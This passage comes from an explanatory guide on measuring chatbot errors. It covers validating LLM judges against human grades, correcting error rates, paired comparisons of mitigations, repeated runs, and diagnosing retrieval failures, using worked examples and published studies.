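- A sequence of prompts first asked whether the chatbot had declined to answer. If it had not, the judge classified the answer as equivalent to the reference, incorrect, missing something or containing something extra. In the last two cases, it then decided whether the difference changed the meaning.
- An adaptive prompt let the judge set its own questions, up to a fixed number, and give a confidence between 0 and 1 at each step.

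People had labelled 61 of the answers FALSE or NOT GIVEN, in almost equal numbers. With the single prompt, the six judge models caught 65 to 81 percent of the false answers. The sequence gave the steadiest results when all three labels counted equally, but it was not reliably better at catching errors, with a range of 55 to 87 percent for false answers. With the adaptive prompt, the judges caught 81 to 100 percent. GPT-4o mini, which caught them all, also rejected 21 percent of the correct answers, so it wrongly rejected about 50 answers while catching some 30 false ones. These models date from 2024 and current ones would probably do better, but there is still a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

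### Sending doubtful cases to people

Dang and colleagues multiplied the adaptive judge's confidences from all the steps and sent an answer to a person for review if the product fell below a threshold.

One question asked what type of coins a treasure contained. The reference answer specified 2,584 silver coins, the years of minting and the two kings they depicted, while the chatbot said only that the treasure included silver coins. The judge's confidence was 0.7 that the material matched, but 0.5 and 0.3 given the missing details. The product of these figures is about 0.1, so the answer went to a person. The human annotators disagreed about it too. Much of the difficulty came from the reference answer, which contained more than the question asked for and didn't mark which details were essential.

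With a threshold of 0.4 and up to five steps, GPT-4o mini's confidence scores flagged over 90 percent of its wrong labels, and people had to review less than 30 percent of the answers. At the same setting, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores flagged only about 60 percent of its wrong labels, and people had to review around 45 percent of the answers. A threshold that works for one judge can therefore fail for another. Because the confidence scores for each step are multiplied together, longer reasoning is also more likely to trigger a review. Five steps at a confidence of 0.8 give 0.33, which is below the threshold, while three give 0.51, which is above it.

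Dang and colleagues chose the threshold by hand, so the shop would have to find its own and test it on fresh answers. It should also have people grade a random sample of the answers the judge was confident about, because otherwise nobody will find the mistakes among them.

### Checking the judge against people

To validate a judge, people grade a set of answers without seeing its grades, and testers compare the two. Here is an invented result for 1,000 of the shop's answers, treating the human grades as correct:

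| | Judge flags as wrong | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 944 answers, or 94.4 percent. Because so few answers are wrong, a judge that passed every answer would do better, agreeing with the people on 96 percent.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for such agreement by chance:

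kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each flagged answers at random at their usual rate. Here it is 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.96, or 88.6 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.51. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that passes everything.

Kappa doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes, so testers need two more figures. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, here 32 of 40, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes, here 912 of 960, or 95 percent.

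Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did a check of this kind in *TEA-Bench*. They tested chatbots that support people in emotional distress and can look up things such as the weather or nearby places. A judge model flagged any reply containing a factual detail that came from neither the user nor a look-up. This tested groundedness, so a true detail from the chatbot's memory counted as a hallucination. Three people then checked 50 replies each, 150 in total.

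The annotators judged 89 percent of the replies that the detector flagged to be hallucinations, and kappa was 0.70. Sui and colleagues conclude that the detector is reliable. Their figures work out to 57 flagged replies, of which 51 were among the 67 that the annotators considered hallucinated. The detector's specificity was about 93 percent, but its sensitivity was only 76 percent, so it missed about one hallucination in four. With 67 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 85 percent.

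Each reply had only one human grader, so the check can't measure how often people disagree. The annotators also followed the detector's own instructions, so they would have repeated any mistake in its definition of a hallucination. The shop can avoid both problems by having two people grade some of the same answers against the refund policy itself rather than the judge's prompt.

### Correcting the error rate

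Testers who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true error rate from the rate it reports. The judge flags some wrong answers rightly and some correct answers by mistake, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. (They measure accuracy instead of errors, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here, and the reverse.) If the shop's judge flags 8 percent of a new batch of answers, the calculation is:

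(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

The real error rate is half the reported one. In the table for 1,000 answers, 48 of the 80 flagged answers are false alarms. Developers who tried to fix all 80 would spend most of their time on correct answers.

A judge can overstate or understate the error rate, depending on how common errors are. One that catches 80 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct ones will overstate the rate when fewer than 20 percent of answers are wrong, and understate it when more are. In the TEA-Bench check, where hallucinations were common, the detector flagged 38 percent of replies, while people found hallucinations in 45 percent.

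The corrected figure depends on how accurate the estimates behind it are. If the shop's judge really has a specificity of 93 percent, the same 8 percent observed rate implies a true rate of 1.4 percent; at 97 percent specificity, it implies 6.5 percent. Lee and colleagues therefore provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test and the human-graded sample. If people had graded 200 correct and 50 wrong answers to measure the judge, and the judge had then graded 1,000 new ones, the interval for the shop's error rate would run from zero to about 8 percent.

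That is little precision for 250 human gradings. If people graded 250 randomly chosen answers and found ten wrong, the interval would be about 2 to 7 percent without a judge. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to make corrected scores more precise than the same amount of human grading. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark. A judge is most likely to improve on human grading alone when about half the answers are wrong. For a chatbot with few errors, people should grade a random sample to estimate the error rate, and the judge can flag likely mistakes in the rest.

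If the shop does use the correction, most of the human grading should go to correct answers, because the judge's false alarms matter most when the chatbot's error rate is low. The sample used to measure the judge doesn't need the same share of wrong answers as the real test. The correction works as long as the judge's accuracy on correct answers is the same in the sample as in the test, and so is its accuracy on wrong answers.

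### When a mitigation changes the judge's mistakes

That last condition can fail when the shop changes its chatbot. Suppose the shop adds citations, so that every answer now ends with a link to a policy page. The answers are no more accurate, and 10 percent are still wrong, but they look better supported and the judge passes more of them. In this invented example, its sensitivity falls from 80 to 60 percent and its specificity rises from 95 to 98 percent:

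| | Before citations | After citations |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Rate the judge reports | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| Corrected with the judge's old figures | 10% | 3.7% |
| Corrected with figures for each version | 10% | 10% |

The judge's error count falls by more than a third, although the answers are no better. Correcting both results with the judge's old sensitivity and specificity makes the false improvement larger.

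Lee and colleagues mention that length and style may influence a judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge can rank two models in the wrong order when it grades one less accurately than the other. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two judge models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because they were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. A correction that assumed each judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for both models increased the false deficit to 33 and 22 points, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference.

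Measuring the judge separately on each model's answers and using a correction method less sensitive to a weak judge put the right model ahead again, but exaggerated its lead to about 14 points. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal, both judges' scores still showed a clear difference of about 4 points.

Fiedler compared different models, not one chatbot with and without citations, and the judges were unusually poor at the biology questions. A good judge with a clear reference answer would probably be harder to mislead. But the mathematics result should concern anyone testing a mitigation, because the improvement they hope to detect may also be only a few points.

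If the links are not part of what is being graded, the shop can remove them before passing the answers to the judge. That won't help when a mitigation changes the length or tone of the text. Either way, people should grade a sample from both versions without knowing which is which, and the shop should calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version. Fiedler recommends publishing those figures with confidence intervals, along with the number of human-graded answers and whether the scores are raw or corrected. If the judge's accuracy clearly differs between the versions, the shop should make a weaker claim about the improvement rather than look for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

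## Comparing the chatbot with and without a mitigation

The shop's chatbot often leaves out exceptions, such as the one for opened in-ear headphones, so its developers add a line to the system prompt: "Check the passages for exceptions and state any that could apply." The old version gives 40 wrong answers on 200 test questions, and the new version gives 26 on the same questions. The added line may have caused the drop, but a newer model, a corrected help page or luck could also explain it.

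Changes that seem sensible can also make answers worse. The ODI, a British research institute, tested language models on questions about UK public services and found that models given examples to follow wrote less and became less accurate. Developers often give a model examples to try to improve its answers, so they might easily have made this change without testing it.

### Changing one thing at a time

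In the basic experiment, both versions answer the same questions with the same language model, documents, search settings and filters, and only the new line differs. Testers send each question to both versions within a few minutes, in random order, so that a fault or update at the model's supplier affects both alike. They also save the passages the search returned, which can help explain why an answer changed.

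The graders then receive all 400 answers in random order, without labels showing which version produced them. Otherwise, a grader who hopes the new line works may grade the new version's borderline answers leniently. Testers can't always hide the version. If every new answer ends with a sentence about exceptions, for example, graders will soon guess which version produced it. A reference answer that lists the essential claims still leaves them less room for leniency. It does the same for a judge model, whose mistakes can also differ between versions.

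### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the version or service that testers compare the new chatbot with. Testers can use different baselines to answer different questions, but the right one for finding out what the mitigation contributes is the previous version.

Comparing the finished chatbot with the bare language model, which has none of the shop's documents or instructions, shows whether what the shop added was worth the effort. But the bare model is easy to beat, because it has probably never seen the current refund policy. A stronger baseline is the bare model with the whole policy pasted into the prompt. If that does as well as the finished chatbot, the shop may not need a document search, at least while its policies are short.

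Customers without a chatbot would probably use the website's search page, so the shop can give some people the search page and others the chatbot, and count how many in each group find the right rule. Very simple baselines are also worth including. In the Warsaw study, a program that always returned the five most popular pages matched the best real search.

If the shop also wants to know whether the chatbot is as accurate as its staff, staff should answer the same questions with the help pages they normally use, and the same graders should mark their answers. People make mistakes even on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of short tasks that are meant to be easy for people. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate tasks without a calculator or web search, and 80.3 percent of their answers were right. On the 136 tasks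 in the final set, 90.8 percent were right. The increase is partly due to selection, because the researchers dropped every task that two or more of the four people got wrong. A shop that removed the questions its staff found difficult would overestimate their accuracy in the same way.

### Testing two mitigations together

Suppose the developers also want the search to return ten passages instead of three. Each change can be on or off, which gives four combinations. Here are invented numbers of wrong answers on the 200 questions:

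| | Three passages | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new line | 40 | 30 |
| With the new line | 26 | 25 |

Added separately to the old version, the extra passages prevent 10 errors and the new line prevents 14. The two changes together leave 25 errors, rather than the 16 that would remain if their effects added up, because they mostly correct the same answers. Once the new line is in place, the extra passages prevent only one more error, which may not be worth the longer wait and higher cost.

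If the shop tested only two of the four combinations, it could draw the wrong conclusion. Comparing the old version with the one that has both changes would show errors falling from 40 to 25, but not that the new line alone achieves almost all of that reduction. An ablation of the finished chatbot would instead make both changes look minor. Errors rise from 25 to 26 without the extra passages and to 30 without the new line, but removing both raises them to 40.

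Two mitigations can also depend on each other. An instruction to state exceptions is useless if the search never returns the page that lists them, and finding that page may not help if the model ignores the exceptions. Each change could then appear ineffective when tested alone, even though the two work well together.

Each added mitigation doubles the number of possible combinations, so four mitigations make 16. A smaller plan tests 10 of them: the chatbot with all four mitigations, with none, with each one alone, and with each one removed in turn. Measuring how much the effects of two mitigations overlap takes more data than comparing two versions of the chatbot, typically about twice as many questions for the same precision.

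### Counting the questions that changed

The totals of 40 and 26 leave out which questions each version got wrong. Because both versions answered the same questions, testers can pair the results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Old version wrong | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The new version corrected 22 errors and made 8 new ones. The net improvement is 14 questions in 200, or 7 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary from one set of 200 questions to another, depends mainly on the 30 questions whose result changed:

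standard error = √(22 + 8 − 14²/200) / 200 = 2.7 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 1.7 to 12.3 points. The new version is probably better, but the improvement could be small.

Testers sometimes treat the two results as if they came from separate sets of questions. The standard error is then larger:

standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.13 × 0.87/200) = 3.7 percentage points

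This gives an interval from about −0.2 to 14.2 points, which includes zero. The interval is wider because it allows for the possibility that, with separate sets, one version might have received harder questions by chance. That can't happen when both versions answer the same questions, so using the wider interval ignores information the shop already has.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, applies the same idea. It ignores the 152 questions that both versions got right and the 18 that both got wrong. If the new line made no difference, each of the other 30 would be as likely to change for the worse as for the better, like the toss of a coin. Thirty tosses produce a split of 22 to 8, or a more uneven one in either direction, about 1.6 percent of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant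 if it is below 5 percent. For larger numbers of changed questions there is a shortcut:

(22 − 8)² / (22 + 8) = 6.5

A result above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 5 percent.

The confidence interval is more useful than the p-value for deciding whether to keep the new line, because the p-value doesn't measure the size of the improvement. A split of 22 to 8 would give the same p-value of 1.6 percent in a test of 20,000 questions, where the improvement would be only 0.07 percentage points. The p-value also doesn't mean that the new line has a 98.4 percent chance of working.

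A test needs about 240 questions to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the true improvement is 7 points and 15 percent of results change, as here. It needs about 960 to detect an improvement half as large.

### Reading the new errors

The shop should read the eight new errors before it releases the new version. In perhaps five of them, the chatbot tells customers that they can't return opened over-ear headphones, because the model now applies the exception for in-ear headphones too widely. The developers can probably fix this by rewording the help page, but eight unrelated mistakes would be harder to prevent. The new errors may also be more serious than the old ones. If the 22 corrected answers had mostly lacked details about postage, and the eight new errors stop customers from getting refunds, the chatbot may have become worse for customers although it is more accurate.

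Reading the 22 corrections can also help show what caused them. If most concern exceptions, the new line is a likely cause. If most concern delivery times, something else has probably changed, such as the delivery page.

A mitigation can improve results on many questions and worsen them on many others while average accuracy barely changes. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models each benchmark question in several wordings. When they switched on step-by-step reasoning in six sizes of the model Qwen3, average accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 3 percentage points. But the models answered 25 percent of the questions correctly in more of the wordings than before, and 32 percent in fewer. Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting gains and losses separately and tracking the individual questions on which results get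 worse.

### What 50 questions can settle

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a small test can settle. It compares a German university's own chatbot with ChatGPT. The university's chatbot ran by default on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that also powered ChatGPT at the time. The researchers gave both chatbots 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The university's chatbot answered 25 wrongly and ChatGPT 19.

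That is a difference of 12 percentage points, which sounds large. If the two results came from separate sets of questions, the 95 percent interval would run from about 7 points in the university chatbot's favour to 31 points in ChatGPT's. The paired result depends on how many errors the chatbots shared:

| Errors in common | Only the university's chatbot wrong | Only ChatGPT wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
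| 19 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 18 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 12 | 13 | 7 | 26% |
| 0 | 25 | 19 | 45% |

The difference is statistically significant only if the university's chatbot also failed every question that ChatGPT got wrong. If it answered even one of those questions correctly, the p-value rises above 5 percent.

Even a clear difference could not have been traced to one cause, because more than one thing differed. The university had set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, to zero. It had also replaced ChatGPT's instructions with a single sentence, "You're a helpful assistant." An ablation would have changed one of these at a time.

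The university's chatbot did better than ChatGPT on a second benchmark, HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a false answer supplied by someone else. On 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was right 71.9 percent of the time and ChatGPT 70.1 percent. With that many examples, even a 1.8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a chatbot that is good at recognising false answers can still make many errors in its own answers.

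Neither benchmark resembles what people did with the chatbot. Of the 116 survey participants who regularly used both systems, 71 percent used the university's chatbot to check or improve texts, 54 percent to write them and 53 percent to look for information. A misconception test can't show whether the chatbot improves a cover letter or gives the right exam deadline. IMDA recommends public benchmarks only where they represent the context in which people will use the application.

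The same 116 people reported noticing fewer false statements from the university's chatbot than from ChatGPT. Because the university's chatbot did worse on TruthfulQA, Hannig and colleagues suggest that the university's logo and the lack of a warning in the chat window may have made users less alert. This is plausible, but the evidence that users were mistaken is a difference of six answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions they probably never asked. A better test would check both chatbots' answers to the users' real questions.

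### Repeated runs and different wordings

A chatbot can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Some of this variation comes from the temperature setting, but a temperature of zero doesn't remove all of it. Faghih and colleagues repeated questions with models set to always pick the most probable next word. Depending on the model and benchmark, the answer changed from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of the comparisons, because the systems running the models did not always produce identical text.

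Rewording a question usually affects correctness more than repeating it does. In a separate test with some randomness switched on, the researchers gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and ran each wording five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness varied more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, one small Qwen3 model's answers disagreed in 6.6 percent of comparisons when the wording stayed the same and in 17.2 percent when it changed. These were mostly small or older models, and the best current ones are probably more consistent, but the shop can easily check its own.

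The shop can start by running the old version twice on all 200 questions. If five answers change from right to wrong between the two runs, perhaps five of the eight new errors were also due to chance rather than the new line. The shop can then run each of the eight questions with new errors ten more times on both versions to see which errors persist.

Repeated runs make the result for each question more reliable, but they don't create new questions. Suppose the shop runs each of its 200 questions five times and gets 1,000 answers per version. If it treats them as 1,000 separate questions, its confidence interval will be much too narrow. The usual correction divides the number of answers by this factor:

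1 + (runs per question − 1) × correlation between runs

The correlation is 1 if every run of a question gives the same result, and 0 if runs of the same question are no more alike than runs of different questions. At a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as running 238 independent questions once each, which is 38 more than the 200 questions actually used.

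Testers can calculate each version's error rate for each question, subtract one from the other, and work out the interval from the 200 differences. If the test includes several wordings of a question, testers average the results for that question, which is called clustering by question. New questions usually add more precision than extra runs, but a few reruns or rewordings are still useful for finding unstable answers. Faghih and colleagues found that asking half the questions in two wordings each, which takes as many prompts as asking every question once, estimated average performance about as precisely as the usual accuracy score on five of six benchmarks.

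Answers can also change over weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to rules on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, but in a handful of cases there were "clear failures of consistency", and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Some chatbots also presented outdated information as current.

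When a public chatbot's answer changes from one day to the next, an outside tester usually can't tell whether the company updated the product or the wording varied by chance. The shop can distinguish the two by keeping the model, documents and settings fixed and recording them with each answer. It also needs to check that the answers are correct, because a chatbot could consistently give last year's 30-day limit every day for ten weeks.

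### Requiring every answer to be right

Average accuracy can hide unreliable answers. If the shop's chatbot gives the correct refund deadline nine times out of ten, it scores 90 percent on that question, but one customer in ten gets the wrong date. A stricter method is to ask each question several times and count it as passed only if every answer is right.

*Humanity's First Exam* uses a score of this kind. Kelly and colleagues arranged its 544 tasks in 136 families, each with one original task and three close variants. A typical task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In the study, 18 models attempted each task six times. On a single try, the best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all four tasks in a family right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same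 five models averaged 86 percent on this score, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

The researchers used the six runs to estimate the chance that a model gets a task right four times out of four. A model that got a task right in five of the six runs has an accuracy of 83 percent on that task but a 33 percent chance of four correct answers, because four runs drawn at random are all correct only if the wrong run is one of the two left out. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four tasks.

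OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row for about 70 percent of families. It actually did so for 92.4 percent, because its errors were concentrated in a few tasks that it repeatedly got wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half of the missing points came from tasks that a model failed all six times, and the other half from tasks it sometimes got right. The shop can use the same distinction, because a question its chatbot always gets wrong often has a definite cause, such as a missing page, while one it occasionally gets wrong may need clearer instructions or a fixed answer.

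The strict score makes small differences look large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Kelly and colleagues point out that the gap is expected to widen because one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole family. The larger gap doesn't mean that 29 percent more users would get a wrong answer. Most customers ask the shop's chatbot a question once, so the average error rate describes their experience better. The strict score is useful for rules that hundreds of customers will ask about in slightly different words.

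The figures also don't measure how often these models fail on ordinary questions. The researchers kept a task only if at least one model in a panel had already failed it, and more than half of the tasks include a picture. On the text-only tasks, the nine best models had strict scores of 83 to 97 percent. None of the tasks involved a company's documents. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers resampled whole families instead of single answers. The shop should likewise resample whole groups of questions about the same rule.

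### Upgrades, tuning and the choice of measure

A model upgrade during the test can ruin the comparison, even if the shop changes nothing itself. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their tasks, but Google retired it before the final evaluation and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They left the older model out of the results. The shop should specify an exact model version, save the version reported with each answer, and rerun the old chatbot alongside the new one instead of relying on last month's score. If it has to upgrade, it can test both models with and without the new line, as with any other pair of changes.

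The model's settings matter as much as its version. Many current models let developers choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Raising this setting from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 63.1 to 80.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 35.3 percent at the low setting to 67.6 percent at the highest. A developer who added a new instruction and raised the reasoning setting on the same day could easily credit the instruction with the whole gain.

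Repeated tuning on the test questions is harder to notice. If the developers try ten instructions that have no real effect, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement is about 22 percent. The final comparison therefore has to use the held-out questions. Kelly and colleagues also held questions back, publishing only 112 of their 544 tasks.

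Choosing the measure after seeing the results also creates false successes. The shop could count false statements, missing exceptions or outdated answers, for all questions or only those about refunds, in one run or five. Some of these figures will probably improve even if the new line does nothing. Even when two versions really differ, the choice of measure can determine which one looks better. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with almost the same average performance. In about half of the pairs, one model did better when it had to answer only one of five wordings of a question correctly, and the other did better when all five answers had to be right.

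Before the test, the shop should write down its main measure, the questions, the number of runs, and the smallest improvement that would justify the cost. It should also decide how to count refusals, since a chatbot can make fewer errors by refusing to answer more questions. *Humanity's First Exam* counted refusals as failures, which gave Claude Opus 5.5 a strict score of 63.0 percent instead of 67.4 percent.

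If the shop needs several main measures, it can use a stricter threshold for each. Hannig and colleagues did this in their survey to test six hypotheses they had registered in advance. Using the Holm correction, they ordered the six p-values from smallest to largest and compared the smallest with 5 percent divided by six, the next with 5 percent divided by five, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeded its threshold. The fourth hypothesis was that people think more about energy use with the university's chatbot than with ChatGPT. Its p-value of 3 percent would have been significant in a single test, but it was above the corrected threshold of 1.67 percent, so they rejected the hypothesis.

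## Testing whether retrieval reduces errors

Retrieval is easy to switch off, so testers can compare a chatbot's errors with and without it. If errors don't fall as much as hoped, the comparison alone doesn't show why. The search may have missed the right passage, in which case the documents or the search need work. Or the model may have received the passage and not followed it, which calls for a different model or different instructions.

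### From a policy page to an answer

Before any customer asks a question, a program splits the shop's documents into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the model does the same with it, and the search looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers. The headphones question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage on refunds is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on battery life is (1, 0). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

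refunds: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
battery life: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

The refund passage ranks first. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many systems combine this search with a keyword search. Both searches are fast but rough, so a slower model called a re-ranker often follows. It reads the question together with each of perhaps 50 candidate passages and puts the best few at the top. The language model then uses those few to write the answer.

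Any of these steps can lose the passage. If the splitting program cuts the refund page in the wrong place, the exception for in-ear headphones may end up in a passage that reads only "This does not apply once the customer has opened the box." That passage doesn't mention headphones or refunds, so the search has little to match. Copying the page's heading into every passage usually fixes this.

The model can also make errors even when it is given the right passage. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists several such errors, including misreading the passage, leaving out critical details, relying on what the model learned in training, and adding two figures incorrectly.

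### Retrieval precision and recall

Two measures describe the search on its own. Retrieval precision is the share of the returned passages that are relevant, and retrieval recall is the share of all the relevant passages that the search returned. (The precision of an answer, which counts correct claims, is a different measure.)

Say the shop's knowledge base has four passages relevant to the headphones question: the 14-day limit, the postage rule, the processing time and the in-ear exception. The search returns five passages. Three are relevant, and the other two are about television returns and headphone warranties.

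retrieval precision = 3/5 = 60%
retrieval recall = 3/4 = 75%

If the search returned ten passages, including all four relevant ones, recall would rise to 100 percent and precision would fall to 40 percent. That is often a good trade, because a model can ignore a passage it doesn't need but can't use one it never received. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions. When two of five good passages were replaced with similar-looking ones that lacked the answer, the share of answered questions that exactly matched the reference fell only from 56.9 to 54.9 percent. Three good passages remained, however, so the result doesn't show how well a model answers with one good passage among nine bad ones.

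A search with 75 percent recall can still miss a passage that the customer needs. If it misses the in-ear exception, some customers will send back headphones that the shop won't accept. Testers should therefore mark the essential passages for each question and count how often the search returns all of them.

### Four runs of the same questions

To find out where the errors come from, testers can put the same questions to the same model four times: with no documents, with the passages the search finds, with the correct passages supplied by hand, and with irrelevant passages. Here are four invented sets of results, showing the percentage of correct answers:

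| No documents | Search results | Correct passages | Irrelevant passages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 92 | 18 | The search misses the right passages |
| 20 | 58 | 62 | 19 | The model doesn't follow the passages |
| 88 | 89 | 91 | 87 | The model already knew the answers |
| 60 | 48 | 90 | 30 | Poor passages mislead the model |

The chatbot's score when given the correct passages is roughly the highest that better search could achieve. A chatbot that scores 55 percent with its own search and 92 percent with the correct passages has a search problem. If the scores are 58 and 62 percent, even a perfect search would help little. Testers should read some of the failures before concluding that the model is at fault, since the shop's page may be unclear or the reference answer wrong.

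The run with irrelevant passages needs separate counts of wrong answers and refusals. A model that gets 18 percent of the answers right is behaving well if it declines the rest, but guessing if it gets 70 percent wrong. The passages should rank highly in the search without containing the answer, because a page on an unrelated topic, such as store opening hours, would be too easy to dismiss.

If the system prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages supplied, a model that follows this instruction will decline every question in the run without documents, and retrieval will look more useful than it is. Testers have to remove the instruction for that run. They should also run the model with documents but without the instruction, to separate the effect of the documents from that of the instruction.

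A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the passage. The shop can check by changing the 14-day limit to 21 days in a test copy of the page. If the model still answers "14 days", it isn't using the page. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* also replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, but its aim was to see whether models would decline to answer. Instructing them to decline didn't work, so a shop probably can't rely on a prompt to stop its chatbot from repeating the terms on last year's refund page.

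### Sorting the errors one by one

Testers can also classify each error in an ordinary run. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) does this with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. It counts an answer as a hallucination if the passages supplied don't support it, even if the answer is correct. A wrong answer that the passages do support counts as a retrieval error if the right passage was missing and a reasoning error if it was there.

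They tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models, and the choice of embedding model mattered far more:

| Embedding model | Found the right passage | Correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% |
| Google's Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% |

Poor search also led to more unsupported answers. GPT-5.2 gave them 3 percent of the time with the best embedding model and 18 percent of the time with Google's. The sorting rule counts these answers as hallucinations, so a developer who looked only at the labels would underestimate how much a better search could help.

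Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the winning embedding model. They also deliberately worded the questions differently from the passages, which makes the search harder than usual. Their measure of the search is too strict because it counts only the labelled passage. With OpenAI's embedding model, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 questions correctly, but the search found the labelled passage for only 52 questions. At least 25 correct answers therefore came without that passage, and at least 21 of those had support from other passages. A run with no documents would have shown how many questions the model could answer without retrieval.

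### Legal research tools in 2024

The best-known test of commercial retrieval products is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of legal research tools. It compared Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4, which was given no documents. The tests ran between March and May 2024, so the figures describe the products as they were more than two years ago.

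The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the products had failed. Eighty were general legal research questions, including some bar exam practice questions. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

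People graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer's claim. It counted as accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources, and as incomplete if the tool declined or gave no sources. A partial answer with no false statements could still count as accurate. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the other grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grades on 85.4 percent of them, a kappa of 0.77.

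| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

All three products hallucinated on a smaller share of the questions than GPT-4, but much of that advantage came from answering less often. When incomplete answers are excluded, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth of its answers and Ask Practical Law AI in roughly half. Magesh and colleagues found that when the Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

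The comparison also does not isolate the effect of retrieval. The products had their own prompts and undisclosed processing steps, and only Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably discouraged it from declining to answer. An ablation would have required testing the same product with its search switched off, which no outsider could do.

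*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal sources, shows a larger gap by comparing the 17 to 33 percent for the legal tools with a rate of at least 58 percent for general-purpose models. The 58 percent figure comes from an earlier study with different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much retrieval reduced errors.

The products did show users which documents they had found, so the researchers could estimate the causes of the hallucinations. Several causes could apply to one answer:

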